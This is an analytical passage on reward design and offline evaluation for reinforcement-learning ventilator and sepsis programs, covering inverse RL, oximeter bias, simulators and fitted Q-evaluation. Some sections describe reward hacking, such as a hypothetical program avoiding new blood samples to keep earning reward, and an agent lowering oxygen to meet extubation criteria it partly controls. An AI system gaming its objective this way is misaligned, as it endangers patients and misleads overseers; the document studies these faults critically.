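Clinicians balance gas exchange against lung protection every day without writing down how much weight they give each. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer those weights from clinicians' recorded actions by looking for a reward that would make those actions good choices.

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied this to records from MIMIC-III. Their program decided when to take patients off the ventilator and how much propofol, a sedative, to give them, so the study doesn't cover PEEP or tidal volume. They used the same form of reward as Prasad's team and had the program learn its seven weights. The method assumes that clinicians usually choose actions with high Q-values but sometimes don't:

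Probability of an action ∝ exp(α × Q-value)

A large α describes clinicians who nearly always take the best action, and an α of zero describes clinicians who choose at random. The program tries many sets of weights, calculates the Q-values for each, and favours the sets that make the recorded actions most likely. These are the weights it settled on:

| Part of the reward | Learned weight |
|---|---|
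| Vital signs in range | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it with FiO2, PEEP or saturation outside the limits | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Going back on it | 0.02 |

With these weights, the program matched 53.9% of the clinicians' actions in the test records, compared with 53.5% when all seven weights were equal, at about 0.14 each. Two quite different rewards therefore explain the recorded care about equally well, and we can't tell from the records which of them, if either, the clinicians had in mind. The weights still matter, since three sets that the team chose at random matched only 14 to 24%.

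The overall match also combines an easy task with a hard one. The program agreed with clinicians 99.7% of the time about whether the patient should be on the ventilator. But it made that decision every ten minutes, and a patient's status changes so rarely that a rule that never changed it would probably have scored almost as well. The program agreed with clinicians 54.2% of the time on the propofol dose, which had four possible levels.

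Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. The second priority is doubtful, because their published formula adds the term for time on the ventilator instead of subtracting it, and they kept all the weights positive. If the program used the formula as printed, its largest weight rewards keeping the patient on the ventilator. The very small weight on going back on the ventilator is also hard to accept as a clinical preference, since they describe premature removal of the tube as a cause of complications.

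The team counted care as expert if the patient came off the ventilator successfully after a single intubation, and as non-expert if staff had to intubate the patient more than once. The program matched 44.5% of the propofol doses in the expert group and 63.4% in the non-expert group. A method meant to recover expert judgement should not fit non-expert care better, although doses in that group may simply have been easier to predict. The team had also excluded patients who did not leave hospital successfully, so the program learned nothing from decisions that preceded a death.

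#### When the recorded care is not a good model

Even a perfect inverse method would recover the clinicians' mistakes along with their judgement. Recorded tidal volumes are often larger than lung-protective guidelines recommend. In VentAI's test data, about 81% of the clinicians' choices were above 7.5 mL/kg. Weights learned from such records would imply that clinicians care little about tidal volume.

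Some of those clinicians had good reasons. Many of the patients did not have ARDS, and the case for breaths of 6 mL/kg is weaker for them. Other patients may have needed larger breaths to control severe acidosis. But if a clinician sets tidal volume from a short, heavy patient's actual weight instead of the predicted weight, the breaths will be too large. The formula for the probability of an action allows for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but this mistake always makes the breaths larger, so in thousands of records it looks the same as a preference for larger breaths.

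Den Hengst, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Guideline informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, use published guidelines to guard against this kind of problem. Their framework includes safety constraints and uses the guidelines to change the reward so that it balances short-term and long-term results. They added ventilation guidelines to an existing learned system and estimated from past records that this could lower 90-day mortality while keeping ventilation lung-protective. The lung-protection claim is safer than the mortality claim, because the constraints enforce lung protection while the mortality claim depends on a retrospective estimate.

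Guidelines can correct a widespread habit such as giving large breaths, but they help less with balancing gas exchange against lung injury. Limits of 6 mL/kg for tidal volume and 30 cmH2O for plateau pressure don't specify how much carbon dioxide a designer should accept to stay within them. Su and colleagues are running a trial with a broader definition of lung-protective ventilation, with targets for tidal volume, driving pressure, plateau pressure and mechanical power. They will report the time in range separately for each, which should show whether clinicians improved one measure at the expense of another.

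#### Asking for preferences

Researchers can also ask clinicians what they prefer. In preference-based reinforcement learning, which Templin and colleagues review, people compare two courses of treatment and choose the better one. The program then fits a reward that makes their choices likely, often with this formula:

Probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The comparisons can include settings that rarely occur in the records, and clinicians can say what they would prefer to do rather than what they had time to do on a busy night. But they may still judge by the wrong measures. Before the ARMA trial, a clinician comparing two patients after one day might well have preferred the course of the patient receiving larger breaths.

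VentPilot learns from recorded care and incorporates intensivists' preferences, according to Nonalgorithmic, whose short account does not explain how. The developers compared patients in old records by how closely their care had matched VentPilot's recommendations, using weights to make the groups more alike. Patients whose care matched more closely had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

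These differences are very large for a change in ventilator settings. The randomised trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV found a difference of 0.4 days. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic and whose group works on similar methods, suggests that clinicians may agree with an algorithm more often when the patient is easier to manage. Building in intensivists' preferences could strengthen this tendency, because a system that recommends what they like will probably match their decisions most often in routine cases, and those patients tend to leave the ventilator soonest.

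Templin and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning, including Yu's study, recovers only the clinicians' aims and leaves out what patients say they want. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest choosing the reward partly by whether a patient puts survival or quality of life first. This makes sense for the final reward, because people can have strong and differing views on how much time in intensive care they would accept for a better chance of living. But nobody has a personal preference between 1 mmHg of carbon dioxide and 0.17 J/min of mechanical power. The right trade-off between those depends on how much harm each does, and investigators would have to vary them separately and follow patients' outcomes to find out.

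## How a wrong reward leads to harmful settings

A program may recommend bad settings because of a flaw in its reward or in the records it learned from. More data can correct an unreliable estimate, but if the reward is wrong, more data will make the program better at pursuing the wrong aim.

### One recommendation, four possible faults

A reward function is misspecified if one course of treatment earns a higher expected return than another that is better for the patient. This definition does not depend on the records, the algorithm or the hospital, so a misspecified reward would still be wrong for a program that knew the exact effect of every setting. Every published ventilator reward probably ranks some pair of courses wrongly, which matters when the program has to choose between them.

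*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a common form of the fault, in which the measure of success correlates with good actions but doesn't show that one took place. It uses the term reward hacking for unexpected policies that exploit such a flaw to score far higher than they should. A program can do this by avoiding observations that would lower its reward. Suppose a ventilator program could also order blood samples, and its records carried the last PaO2 forward, as IntelliLung's do. After one good result, the program would keep earning points for as long as it ordered no new sample.

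Suppose a trained policy advises lowering the man's PEEP from 10 to 5 cmH2O, although much of his lung has already collapsed. A reward that penalises total mechanical power could explain this. If the lower PEEP let more lung collapse and his compliance fell from 35 to 30 mL/cmH2O, his driving pressure would rise from 12 to 14 cmH2O, but his mechanical power would drop from 20.7 to 16.8 J/min. The policy would receive a higher reward for the lower PEEP even if it had predicted these effects correctly. Three other faults could produce the same advice.

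| Fault | Why a PEEP of 5 scores well | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | The reward counts lower power as a gain and ignores the collapse | A PEEP of 5 still earns more when someone enters its true effects by hand |
| Confounding by indication | Clinicians gave a PEEP of 5 to patients who were less ill | The advantage shrinks with better adjustment for severity and disappears in a randomised comparison |
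| Overrated rare action | Three similar patients had a PEEP of 5 and all lived | The records hold few such cases, and retraining on another sample changes the advice |
| Shift between hospitals | Staff at the training hospital turned such patients face down early, so they needed less PEEP | The program predicts the next saturation well at the training hospital and badly at the new one |

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a policy for treating sepsis from hospital records, then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the algorithm that sorted patients into 100 states. The new policies agreed with the original on just 26% of treatment choices. The reward was the same every time, so it can't explain the differences.

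Confounding is harder to check, because no statistic can show whether the records include everything the clinicians knew. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) tries to reduce it by giving each patient a score, based on ten features, as a stand-in for stable traits such as existing illnesses. Because the score stays fixed throughout ventilation, it can account for differences between patients but not for a patient getting worse on the second day, which is often why clinicians raise PEEP.

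Limiting the actions a program can take can also distort its policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only when to intubate, it intubated noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other way to help patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared once the program could also give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A program that controls only the ventilator might likewise raise PEEP for a patient who needs a drug to remove fluid.

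### From a wrong reward to an injured patient

A misspecified reward injures a patient only if all of these hold:

1. The reward omits a harm or measures it badly.
2. Maximising the reward moves the settings to a region where a higher score means more harm.
3. The records and the safeguards permit those settings.
4. Nobody notices in time.

IntelliLung's reward has no term for pressure or volume, and Lee's has none for carbon dioxide. In principle, a final reward for survival or ventilator-free days covers the missing harms indirectly, since a serious lung injury will eventually kill the patient or prolong ventilation. But the final reward is often too weak or too noisy to teach the program which settings caused the injury. It can also introduce new faults, such as IntelliLung's ranking of some early deaths above slow recoveries.

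### When the oximeter reads too high

Many rewards score oxygen using the finger probe, whose error depends partly on skin tone. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip devices on 903 ventilated patients in 24 English intensive care units. They compared each reading with the oxygen saturation of an arterial blood sample taken immediately afterwards, and measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of relying on recorded ethnicity. Readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin, depending on the device.

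The devices still missed many low saturations. When the true saturation was 92% or less, they read above 94% in 7.6 to 62.2% of measurements in patients with darker skin, and in 1.2 to 26.9% in patients with lighter skin. All five devices also tended to read too high at low saturations, whatever the patient's skin tone.

The NHS had supplied these devices for home use, and the team did not assess the same patients' hospital monitors. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites an earlier study of patients whose oximeters read 92 to 96%. Their true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. According to *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, later studies reached inconsistent conclusions, and race is an imprecise guide to skin colour. Newer sensors may do better. Philips (2026) reports that the accuracy of its latest clip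 sensor varies by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin groups, though this is the manufacturer's own figure.

Rewarding the program for keeping measured saturation within a range magnifies small measurement errors. If the lower limit is 88% and a patient's true saturation is 87%, a probe reading of 88.5% gives the program full reward for an hour that should receive none. Penalties on FiO2 or PEEP make this worse, because they push the program towards the mildest settings that keep the reading in range. The reading would then often be just above 88%, where a slight overestimate hides a shortage of oxygen.

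Clinicians tend to keep oxygen saturation above the target. In UK-ROX, patients assigned to a 90% target averaged 93.3%. A program that held saturation exactly at the target would remove this margin, and patients with the largest pulse oximeter errors would be most at risk of low oxygen. IntelliLung's reward offers some protection because it also scores blood samples, though these may be hours apart. Lee's reward and Chang and Kuo's use only the pulse oximeter.

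Regulators have not settled how manufacturers should test for this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page, it will replace guidance from 2013 once the agency finalises it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the guidance was only a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The recommendations are non-binding and concern manufacturers' applications to sell oximeters, so even a final version would not correct the monitors that hospitals already own.

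### Chang and Kuo's simulated patients

Chang and Kuo's benchmark is the best published example of what happens when a program maximises a flawed ventilator reward. They present the results as a success for reinforcement learning. Their agents (trained programs) met the criteria for removing the breathing tube in up to 95% of severe cases, compared with 39% for a policy based on physicians' recorded choices.

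The simulator uses similar recorded cases to predict what happens to a patient. It describes the patient by age, sex, recent settings, and three hours of heart rate, respiratory rate and SpO2. Each hour the agent chooses FiO2 and the ventilator's breathing rate. The simulator then finds the 100 most similar moments in the records, keeps those in which clinicians chose the same settings, and uses the changes that followed to predict the next hour. If clinicians chose those settings in none of the 100, it labels the action anomalous and the run ends. Clinicians can trace every prediction back to real patients, which they can't do with a neural network.

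Chang and Kuo built the simulator from 70% of 10,633 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. They trained agents on the remaining 30% and, separately, on 3,877 stays from eICU. They then tested the agents on 100 starting states at each level of severity. A run succeeds once the patient has met the criteria for six hours in a row, and fails if this hasn't happened after 120 hours.

Besides the terms for vital signs, time and success, the reward includes small penalties for abrupt changes. A vital sign that jumps by two or more bins costs a third of a point, and a setting that jumps by more than four bins costs half a point. The team compared five versions:

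| Version | Vital-sign terms | Penalty for jumps in settings | Reward for meeting or missing the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | Yes | ±10 |
| No action-stability penalty | Yes | No | ±10 |
| No intermediate reward | No | No | ±10 |
| High extubation reward | Yes | Yes | ±100 |
| No extubation reward | Yes | Yes | 0 |

These are the main results for severe cases, for three of the seven algorithms, trained on MIMIC-IV:

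| Policy | Met the criteria | Ended on an anomalous action | Mean hours to meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician policy | 39% | 2% | 55.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 92% | 8% | 19.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 95% | 5% | 17.2 |
| Double DQN | 95% | 5% | 16.0 |

For every agent, the first two percentages add up to 100. After 120 hours, 59% of severely ill patients under the physician policy had still not met the criteria, compared with none under the agents. The simulator does not include death as an outcome.

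Most of the improvement can't come from maximising the reward, because behaviour cloning, which imitates clinicians and ignores the reward, reached 92%. The way the policies were compared may explain much of the improvement, although Chang and Kuo don't suggest this. Their physician policy reproduces the spread of different clinicians' choices, so its settings probably vary from hour to hour, whereas an agent tends to repeat its preferred action. If a policy drew an acceptable FiO2 70% of the time, independently each hour, it would draw six in a row only 12% of the time. Real choices aren't independent, but variable settings still make it harder to pass a test that requires six steady hours.

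#### An agent that sets part of its own test

The University of Pennsylvania criteria that Chang and Kuo cite require a respiratory rate of at most 30, a heart rate of at most 130, and a saturation of at least 88% on an FiO2 of at most 50%. The original list in Prasad and colleagues also requires a PEEP of at most 8 cmH2O and a pH of at least 7.3. The simulator includes neither, so a patient who needed a PEEP of 16 to keep his saturation at 90% could still pass.

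The published method suggests two further problems that Chang and Kuo do not raise. One is that the agent controls some of the values it is scored on. It sets FiO2 directly, and it sets the ventilator's rate, which is the respiratory rate in a heavily sedated patient. Clinicians usually turn the oxygen down because the patient is improving, so a low FiO2 under their control is a sign of recovery. A program rewarded for meeting criteria that include a low FiO2 may learn to lower the oxygen whether or not the patient has recovered.

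The saturation requirement should prevent this, because the saturation will fall below 88% if the agent turns the oxygen down too far. But the requirement works only if the simulated patient responds as a real one would.

The simulator may also make low FiO2 look harmless. Suppose 100 recorded patients have a saturation of 90% on an FiO2 of 0.6. In 20 of them, a blood sample shows clear improvement, so clinicians lower FiO2 to 0.4 and the saturation stays at 90%. They leave the other 80 on 0.6, because at 0.4 their saturation would fall to 82%. The simulator predicts the effect of 0.4 from only the 20 patients who received it, so it predicts 90% for all 100. If those 20 are still improving, low FiO2 will even appear to help. Matching on earlier settings and vital signs reduces this confounding, but the simulator leaves out the blood gases, PEEP and diagnosis that guided the clinicians.

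A sample run in the paper fits this explanation. The agent lowers FiO2 and the saturation drops. Two hours later it lowers FiO2 again and the saturation recovers, although giving less oxygen doesn't normally raise saturation. The patient's respiratory rate rises at the same time, which may have helped, and one run isn't enough to confirm the explanation.

If both problems are real, they reinforce each other, because the reward encourages a low FiO2 and the simulator doesn't show the resulting fall in saturation. At the bedside, a working probe would show that fall within minutes. A false sign that the patient is ready to come off the ventilator could do more damage. Prasad and colleagues note that removing the tube too early can lead to reintubation and an even longer stay.

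#### Raising the final reward tenfold

When Chang and Kuo raised the final reward from ±10 to ±100, patients met the criteria slightly sooner under some agents. For DQN, one of the algorithms, the average time fell from 17.15 to 15.99 hours. Part of that drop may be chance, because DQN averaged 16.75 hours in the main results. The larger reward also led to more anomalous actions and fewer patients meeting the criteria. Chang and Kuo interpret this as a trade-off between aggressive treatment and safety.

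The larger reward encourages risk. Suppose a patient will otherwise run out of time, which loses 10 points. An aggressive change will either succeed, which gains 10 points, or produce an anomaly, which loses 20 (10 for the anomaly and 10 for missing the criteria). Ignoring the hourly points, the change is worth trying if it succeeds more than one time in three. With the tenfold reward, running out of time loses 100 points, success gains 100 and an anomaly loses 110, so the threshold falls to one time in 21.

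The penalty for an anomalous action was still 10 points, but it had become tiny relative to the rest of the reward. A designer who increases one weight can therefore weaken a safeguard without changing the safeguard itself. This may not be the whole explanation, because agents that learn from records have few examples of anomalous actions.

One result in the benchmark has a different cause. The soft actor-critic algorithm met the criteria in 94% of severe cases after training on MIMIC-IV, but in only 7% after training on eICU, when 69% of its runs ended on an anomalous action. The other six algorithms stayed between 92% and 94%. The reward and the simulator were the same and the amount of training data was similar, so soft actor-critic seems to have been unusually sensitive to differences between hospitals.

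### What the safeguards rule out

Conservative algorithms, excluded combinations of settings and limits on step size protect against some errors. A conservative version of VentAI, for example, would probably not have chosen very small breaths so often. Someone could therefore accept the argument so far and still doubt that a real system with these safeguards would stray far enough from ordinary care to cause unusual harm.

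Keeping a program close to ordinary care doesn't protect patients when ordinary care is harmful. Large breaths were common before ARMA showed that they raised mortality. A conservative program trained on records from that period and rewarded for good blood gases could have recommended breaths of 12 mL/kg without being penalized for choosing a rare setting.

Limiting each action also does little to keep the whole course of treatment close to ordinary care. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis. Every four hours, it chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses, based on which of 750 states the patient is in. Its designers allowed only actions that clinicians took relatively often. According to *Understanding the Artificial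 Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation in 513 of the states, which leaves 237 where at most 5% did.

A series of common actions can add up to a treatment that almost no patient has received. Suppose that in any hour one clinician in ten would lower the FiO2 of a patient like the man by 0.05. A program that did so every hour would take him from 0.6 to 0.3 in six hours. If the hourly decisions were independent, only one recorded patient in a million would have received the same six reductions. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar effect in sepsis records. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched the complete treatment of only about 167 of 3,855 patients.

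Small steps give staff time to intervene. In six hours they can notice falling oxygen saturation, but not an injury that builds up over days.

### Whether anyone would notice

Harm from overstretching the lungs is hard to detect because it looks like the disease getting worse. Harm from a misreading oximeter is hard to detect because the clinician relies on the same false number as the program. Good results on past patient records wouldn't rule out either harm, and the dispute over the AI Clinician shows how misleading such results can be.

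The AI Clinician's reward was 100 points if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if not. It used survival in hospital where longer follow-up was missing. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted the odd published result that a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors usually had a higher estimated return than the clinicians' care.

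Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the program using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and examined its advice for individual patients. One patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period, yet the program advised no treatment. Jeter and colleagues blamed the method of evaluation and the reward. They argue that the program could not learn how fluids and vasopressors affect blood pressure because the reward gave no points for keeping it at a safe level.

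Komorowski and colleagues replied that the rebuilt program was not theirs and that one selected patient proves nothing. They added that the original AI Clinician gave more vasopressor on average than clinicians did, so it had not simply learned to withhold treatment. These are fair objections, and the example provides little evidence about the original program.

Komorowski and colleagues also explained the odd result. Their evaluation method, weighted importance sampling, estimates the value of a no-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. This explanation is correct, but it shows that the method can rank leaving sepsis patients untreated above ordinary care. They had used the same method to show that the AI Clinician was better than clinicians. They see no sign that it biased the results toward their program in the same way, and they acknowledge that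 this kind of evaluation is very difficult.

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, had described the same bias in May 2018. In their evaluation of a similar policy, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate on average. Those patients' stays lasted 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. The team also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program overestimated the benefit of minimal treatment, which clinicians had rarely tried.

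Checking whether patients do better when their care matches a program's advice can also mislead. Gottesman and colleagues found that mortality was lowest when the dose given was close to the one their policy recommended, but the same was true of a policy that chose doses at random and of one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses, and those policies mostly recommended small ones. VentPilot's results come from a similar, though weighted, comparison.

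Komorowski and colleagues have the better argument about the choice of reward. Survival matters to patients, and they point out that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can worsen survival, citing ARMA for oxygenation. A bonus for blood pressure might have helped the program learn, but it might also have led to overtreatment. The AI Clinician is therefore weak evidence that a wrong reward causes harm, and much better evidence that confounding and rare actions can give a doubtful policy an excellent score.

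The episode also gives some reason for optimism, because outside researchers warned of the problem within months, while the program was still a research model. A clinician at the bedside has less time and may not reject bad advice completely. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines whether physicians choose the treatment an AI mentions, an adjacent one or something else. If a program advised a PEEP of 5 for the man, his clinician might reject that setting but still choose 8 instead of 10.

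The studies of learned ventilator policies described so far report no harm to patients, but none of them let a policy set a patient's ventilator, so the absence of reported harm is little evidence that these policies are safe.

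## Testing whether the objective was right

Before a learned policy is used on patients, its developers have to estimate how well it would perform. Most have used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which uses past records to estimate how much reward the policy would earn and gives the result as a single score. Developers need other kinds of evidence to find out whether earning that reward would benefit patients.

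### Scoring a policy from old records

FQE starts with a finished policy and a set of records. The evaluators then work in rounds:

1. Give every combination of state and action a value of zero.
2. For each record, find the action the policy would choose in the next state, and calculate a target from the recorded reward and the current value of that choice.
3. Fit a function, usually a neural network, that predicts these targets from the recorded states and actions.
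4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new values until they settle.
5. Average the values of the policy's own choices over the patients' starting states.

The target in step 2 is:

Target = reward + γ × value of the policy's choice in the next state

Suppose the man's clinicians raised his PEEP to 14 and the reward for the next hour was 0.5 points. In the state that followed, the policy would leave PEEP at 14, and that choice currently has a value of 20. The target for raising PEEP is then 0.5 + 0.99 × 20, or 20.3. The values cover one hour of reward after the first round, and each further round adds another hour.

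Q-learning uses nearly the same calculation, but with the highest-valued action instead of the policy's choice. To score the clinicians, Yousuf and colleagues use the action the clinicians took next. The main advantage of FQE over importance sampling, the method used to score VentAI, is that it doesn't require any patient whose whole treatment matched the policy.

### A perfect estimate of the wrong thing

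The reward in step 2 is the one the designers wrote, so FQE can't show that it is wrong. IntelliLung's formula, with 60% of measurements in range, gives −15.3 to a patient who dies after two days and −40 to one who is alive but still on the ventilator at 30 days. If 100 very sick patients all end in one of those two ways, a policy under which 50 die has an average return of −27.7, which is higher than the −35.1 for a policy under which 20 die.

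A flawless FQE would produce exactly those figures and rank the first policy highest, although 30 more people die under it. More records would make the estimate more precise without changing the ranking. No IntelliLung policy is known to behave like this, but a good FQE score would not rule it out.

FQE also can't show which of two rewards is better. Each score is in the units of its own reward, so IntelliLung's −3.02 can't be compared with another team's 0.87.

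### When the estimate itself is wrong

FQE also has statistical problems that would remain even if the reward were ideal. Like Q-learning, it gives unreliable values to actions that clinicians rarely took, and each round of fitting builds on those errors.

Yousuf's team measured how closely each policy's actions resembled the recorded ones, using a score in which lower means less similar. Implicit Q-learning scored −0.38, conservative Q-learning −28.53 and EDAC −38.13, the reverse of their order by FQE return. A chart of tidal volumes doesn't reveal the mismatch, because EDAC's overall spread looks similar to the clinicians' even though it gives those volumes to different patients. EDAC's similarity score for tidal volume alone is −167.77.

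The same team converted settings into ranges and back into exact numbers, as a clinician would have to do if a program recommended "6 to 8 mL/kg". For most methods of choosing the number, FQE either greatly overestimated the values or did not converge. To limit such errors, the team considered only the 10% of candidate policies closest to the records and chose the one with the highest FQE score. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't correct a poorly chosen reward.

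Importance sampling has a different problem, which is that its estimates can vary widely when a policy is retrained on different splits of the data. In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe built a simpler model similar to VentAI, using data from 7,281 patients. It chose one of five ranges of driving pressure every eight hours, with a reward of +100 if the patient survived to 90 days and −100 if not. They trained it 40 times on different random splits of the data. The estimated returns had a standard deviation of 53 points, equivalent to about 27 percentage points of survival, and nearly half of the policies looked no better than the clinicians.

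Two of the 1,457 patients accounted for 71% of the estimate for one of the policies that looked good. Their weights were 0.46 and 0.25, so the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, was below four. An effective sample size that low is a standard warning sign. When Volkers and colleagues forced their policies to stay closer to clinicians' practice, the estimates became more reliable, and no policy consistently beat the clinicians. The reward was survival, so their difficulty had little to do with a poor choice of objective.

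### Ninety-eight simulated patients

*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests policies in a second way that doesn't depend on what clinicians tried. Yu, Liu and colleagues ran each policy on 98 digital twins, using a simulator of the lungs and circulation derived from the one Chikhani's team used. They drew each twin's compliance, airway resistance and starting blood gases from ranges calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital, so each twin is a plausible patient but not necessarily a copy of a real one. The policy set PEEP, FiO2, rate, inspiratory pressure and the ratio of inhalation to exhalation. The simulator calculated the twin's response, and the policy then set them again.

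The team set three limits: a PaO2 of at least 60 mmHg, a PaCO2 of at most 60 mmHg and a peak pressure of at most 35 cmH2O. The table shows each policy's FQE score and how often it met all three limits. T-CQL is the team's own system, and BCQ is another method that keeps a policy close to the records. The clinicians' row shows practice in the MIMIC records.

| Policy | FQE score | Met all three limits | Lowered driving pressure |
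|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% | 44.9% |

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* relied on FQE to conclude that DeepVent outperforms physicians. Here DeepVent again scored far above the clinicians by FQE, but it met the limits less often than they did.

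These percentages correspond to small whole numbers of twins: 34 for DeepVent, 43 for the clinicians and 47 for T-CQL. The team describes them as averages over five runs, but such averages would seldom all be whole numbers. A lead of four twins is too small to show that T-CQL is better than the clinicians. DeepVent's deficit of nine is stronger evidence of a difference, though still not conclusive, and it is in the opposite direction to the FQE result. Even T-CQL missed at least one limit in more than half of the twins.

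Yu and colleagues take the mismatch as evidence that evaluation from old records is unreliable. It may be, but their experiment changed both the evaluation method and the outcomes measured. FQE scored policies on survival, APACHE II and driving pressure, while the twins tested them on blood gases and peak pressure. The reward covers blood gases only through APACHE II, where they are a small part of the total. A policy could therefore do well under FQE and badly on the twins even if FQE were perfectly accurate, and in that case the reward would be at fault.

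Scoring the policies in the twins with the original reward would help to separate the two explanations. If DeepVent earned a high reward there while breaking the limits, the reward would be wrong, whereas a low reward would mean that the FQE estimate was wrong. The comparison could only be partial, because a model of the lungs and circulation can't show whether a patient would survive to 90 days. It would also help to know which limit each policy missed. Frequent failures on PaCO2 would suggest that the policies had lowered driving pressure by ventilating too little.

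The same thing may also show in the team's mortality estimates. If the reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, with little discounting, the clinicians' estimated mortality of 27% implies a return of 0.46, which is exactly their FQE score. DeepVent's 19% implies 0.62 and T-CQL's 16% implies 0.68, but their FQE scores are much higher, at 0.79 and 0.87. The difference must come from the step rewards or from overestimation.

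#### What a twin can't show

A simulator built on physiology, or digital twin, is good at catching errors that show up in gases and pressures. In a twin, lowering FiO2 lowers the oxygen in the air sacs and then the saturation, regardless of what clinicians did in the past, so low FiO2 would not look harmless, though it may in Chang and Kuo's simulator. A twin would also quickly expose a policy whose reward ignored carbon dioxide.

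Injury is much harder to simulate. The published description of the twins does not include any process by which a week of large breaths would inflame or tear a lung. A modeller could add one, but would first have to assume that driving pressure, mechanical power or something else causes the damage, and the simulated results would then support that assumption whether or not it was correct.

The three limits are proxies too. The twins are on pressure control, so a peak of 35 cmH2O with a PEEP of 10 leaves 25 cmH2O for inflating the lungs. At the man's compliance of 35 mL/cmH2O, that would give breaths of 875 mL, or 12.5 mL/kg, slightly more than the breaths that raised mortality in ARMA. His carbon dioxide would be low and his oxygen would probably improve, so he could meet all three limits. Such a policy would score worse in the driving-pressure column, but not on the headline rate of compliance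 with the limits.

Higher PEEP presents a similar problem. In Chikhani's version of the simulator, it raised PaO2 but reduced oxygen delivery, which the limits don't cover. T-CQL chose slightly higher PEEP than the clinicians did. Experts also set the limits differently. A PaCO2 of 58 mmHg is acceptable to Yu's team but out of range for IntelliLung, while a PaO2 of 57 mmHg is acceptable to IntelliLung but out of range for Yu's team.

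Even so, the twins are a real advance on FQE alone, because the team judged the policies by something other than their own reward. Nonalgorithmic relays a warning from a review of digital twins for circulatory support that testing a policy in the simulator used to optimise it provides no independent confirmation. Yu's team avoided this problem by training T-CQL on hospital records and using the twins only for testing.

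### Other ways to catch a wrong reward

The table applies five other checks, which catch different faults, to rewards like those in earlier sections. In silent running, the program makes recommendations for live patients, but staff can't see the recommendations and treat as usual.

| Fault in the reward | Outcomes kept out of the reward | Digital twin | Clinician review | Silent running | Randomised trial |
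|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No term for carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | Probably | As disagreement with staff | Yes |
| No term for breath size | Pressures only | Pressures only | If reviewers object to large breaths | As disagreement with staff | If large enough |
| Early death outscores slow recovery | Yes, by counting deaths | No | Unlikely | No | If large enough |
| Oximeter reads too high | With blood samples | Only if the twin's sensor errs too | Unlikely | With blood samples | With blood samples |

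The easiest check is to rerun FQE with something else in place of the reward, such as a point for every death or for every hour with a driving pressure above 15 cmH2O. This estimates how many deaths or such hours would occur under the policy. Roggeveen and colleagues did a limited version of this by changing the reward's weights, and 44% of the policies that had looked good no longer did.

Rerunning FQE works best with outcomes that the reward leaves out. Lee and colleagues report the gain in saturation and the share of aggressive settings separately, which is clearer than a single total, but both are already in their reward. PaCO2 would have been a better test, because it is in their records but not in their reward. A rerun still has all of FQE's statistical weaknesses, and it can't measure harm that nobody recorded.

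Clinicians reviewing individual recommendations can spot advice that makes no sense for a particular patient, even when the average score is excellent. *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, a poster from the IntelliLung project, describes plans for systematic reviews of this kind on recorded data before the program runs silently. Reviewers are less likely to notice errors they share, such as the use of large breaths, which was common before ARMA. They also judge one decision at a time, so they might miss an objective that ranks early deaths above slow recoveries if no single recommendation looks absurd.

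Silent running tests the program on data as they arrive, with missing values, late blood results and patients unlike those in the training records. But no patient receives the recommended settings, so staff can't observe their effects, and disagreement alone doesn't show whether the staff or the program is right.

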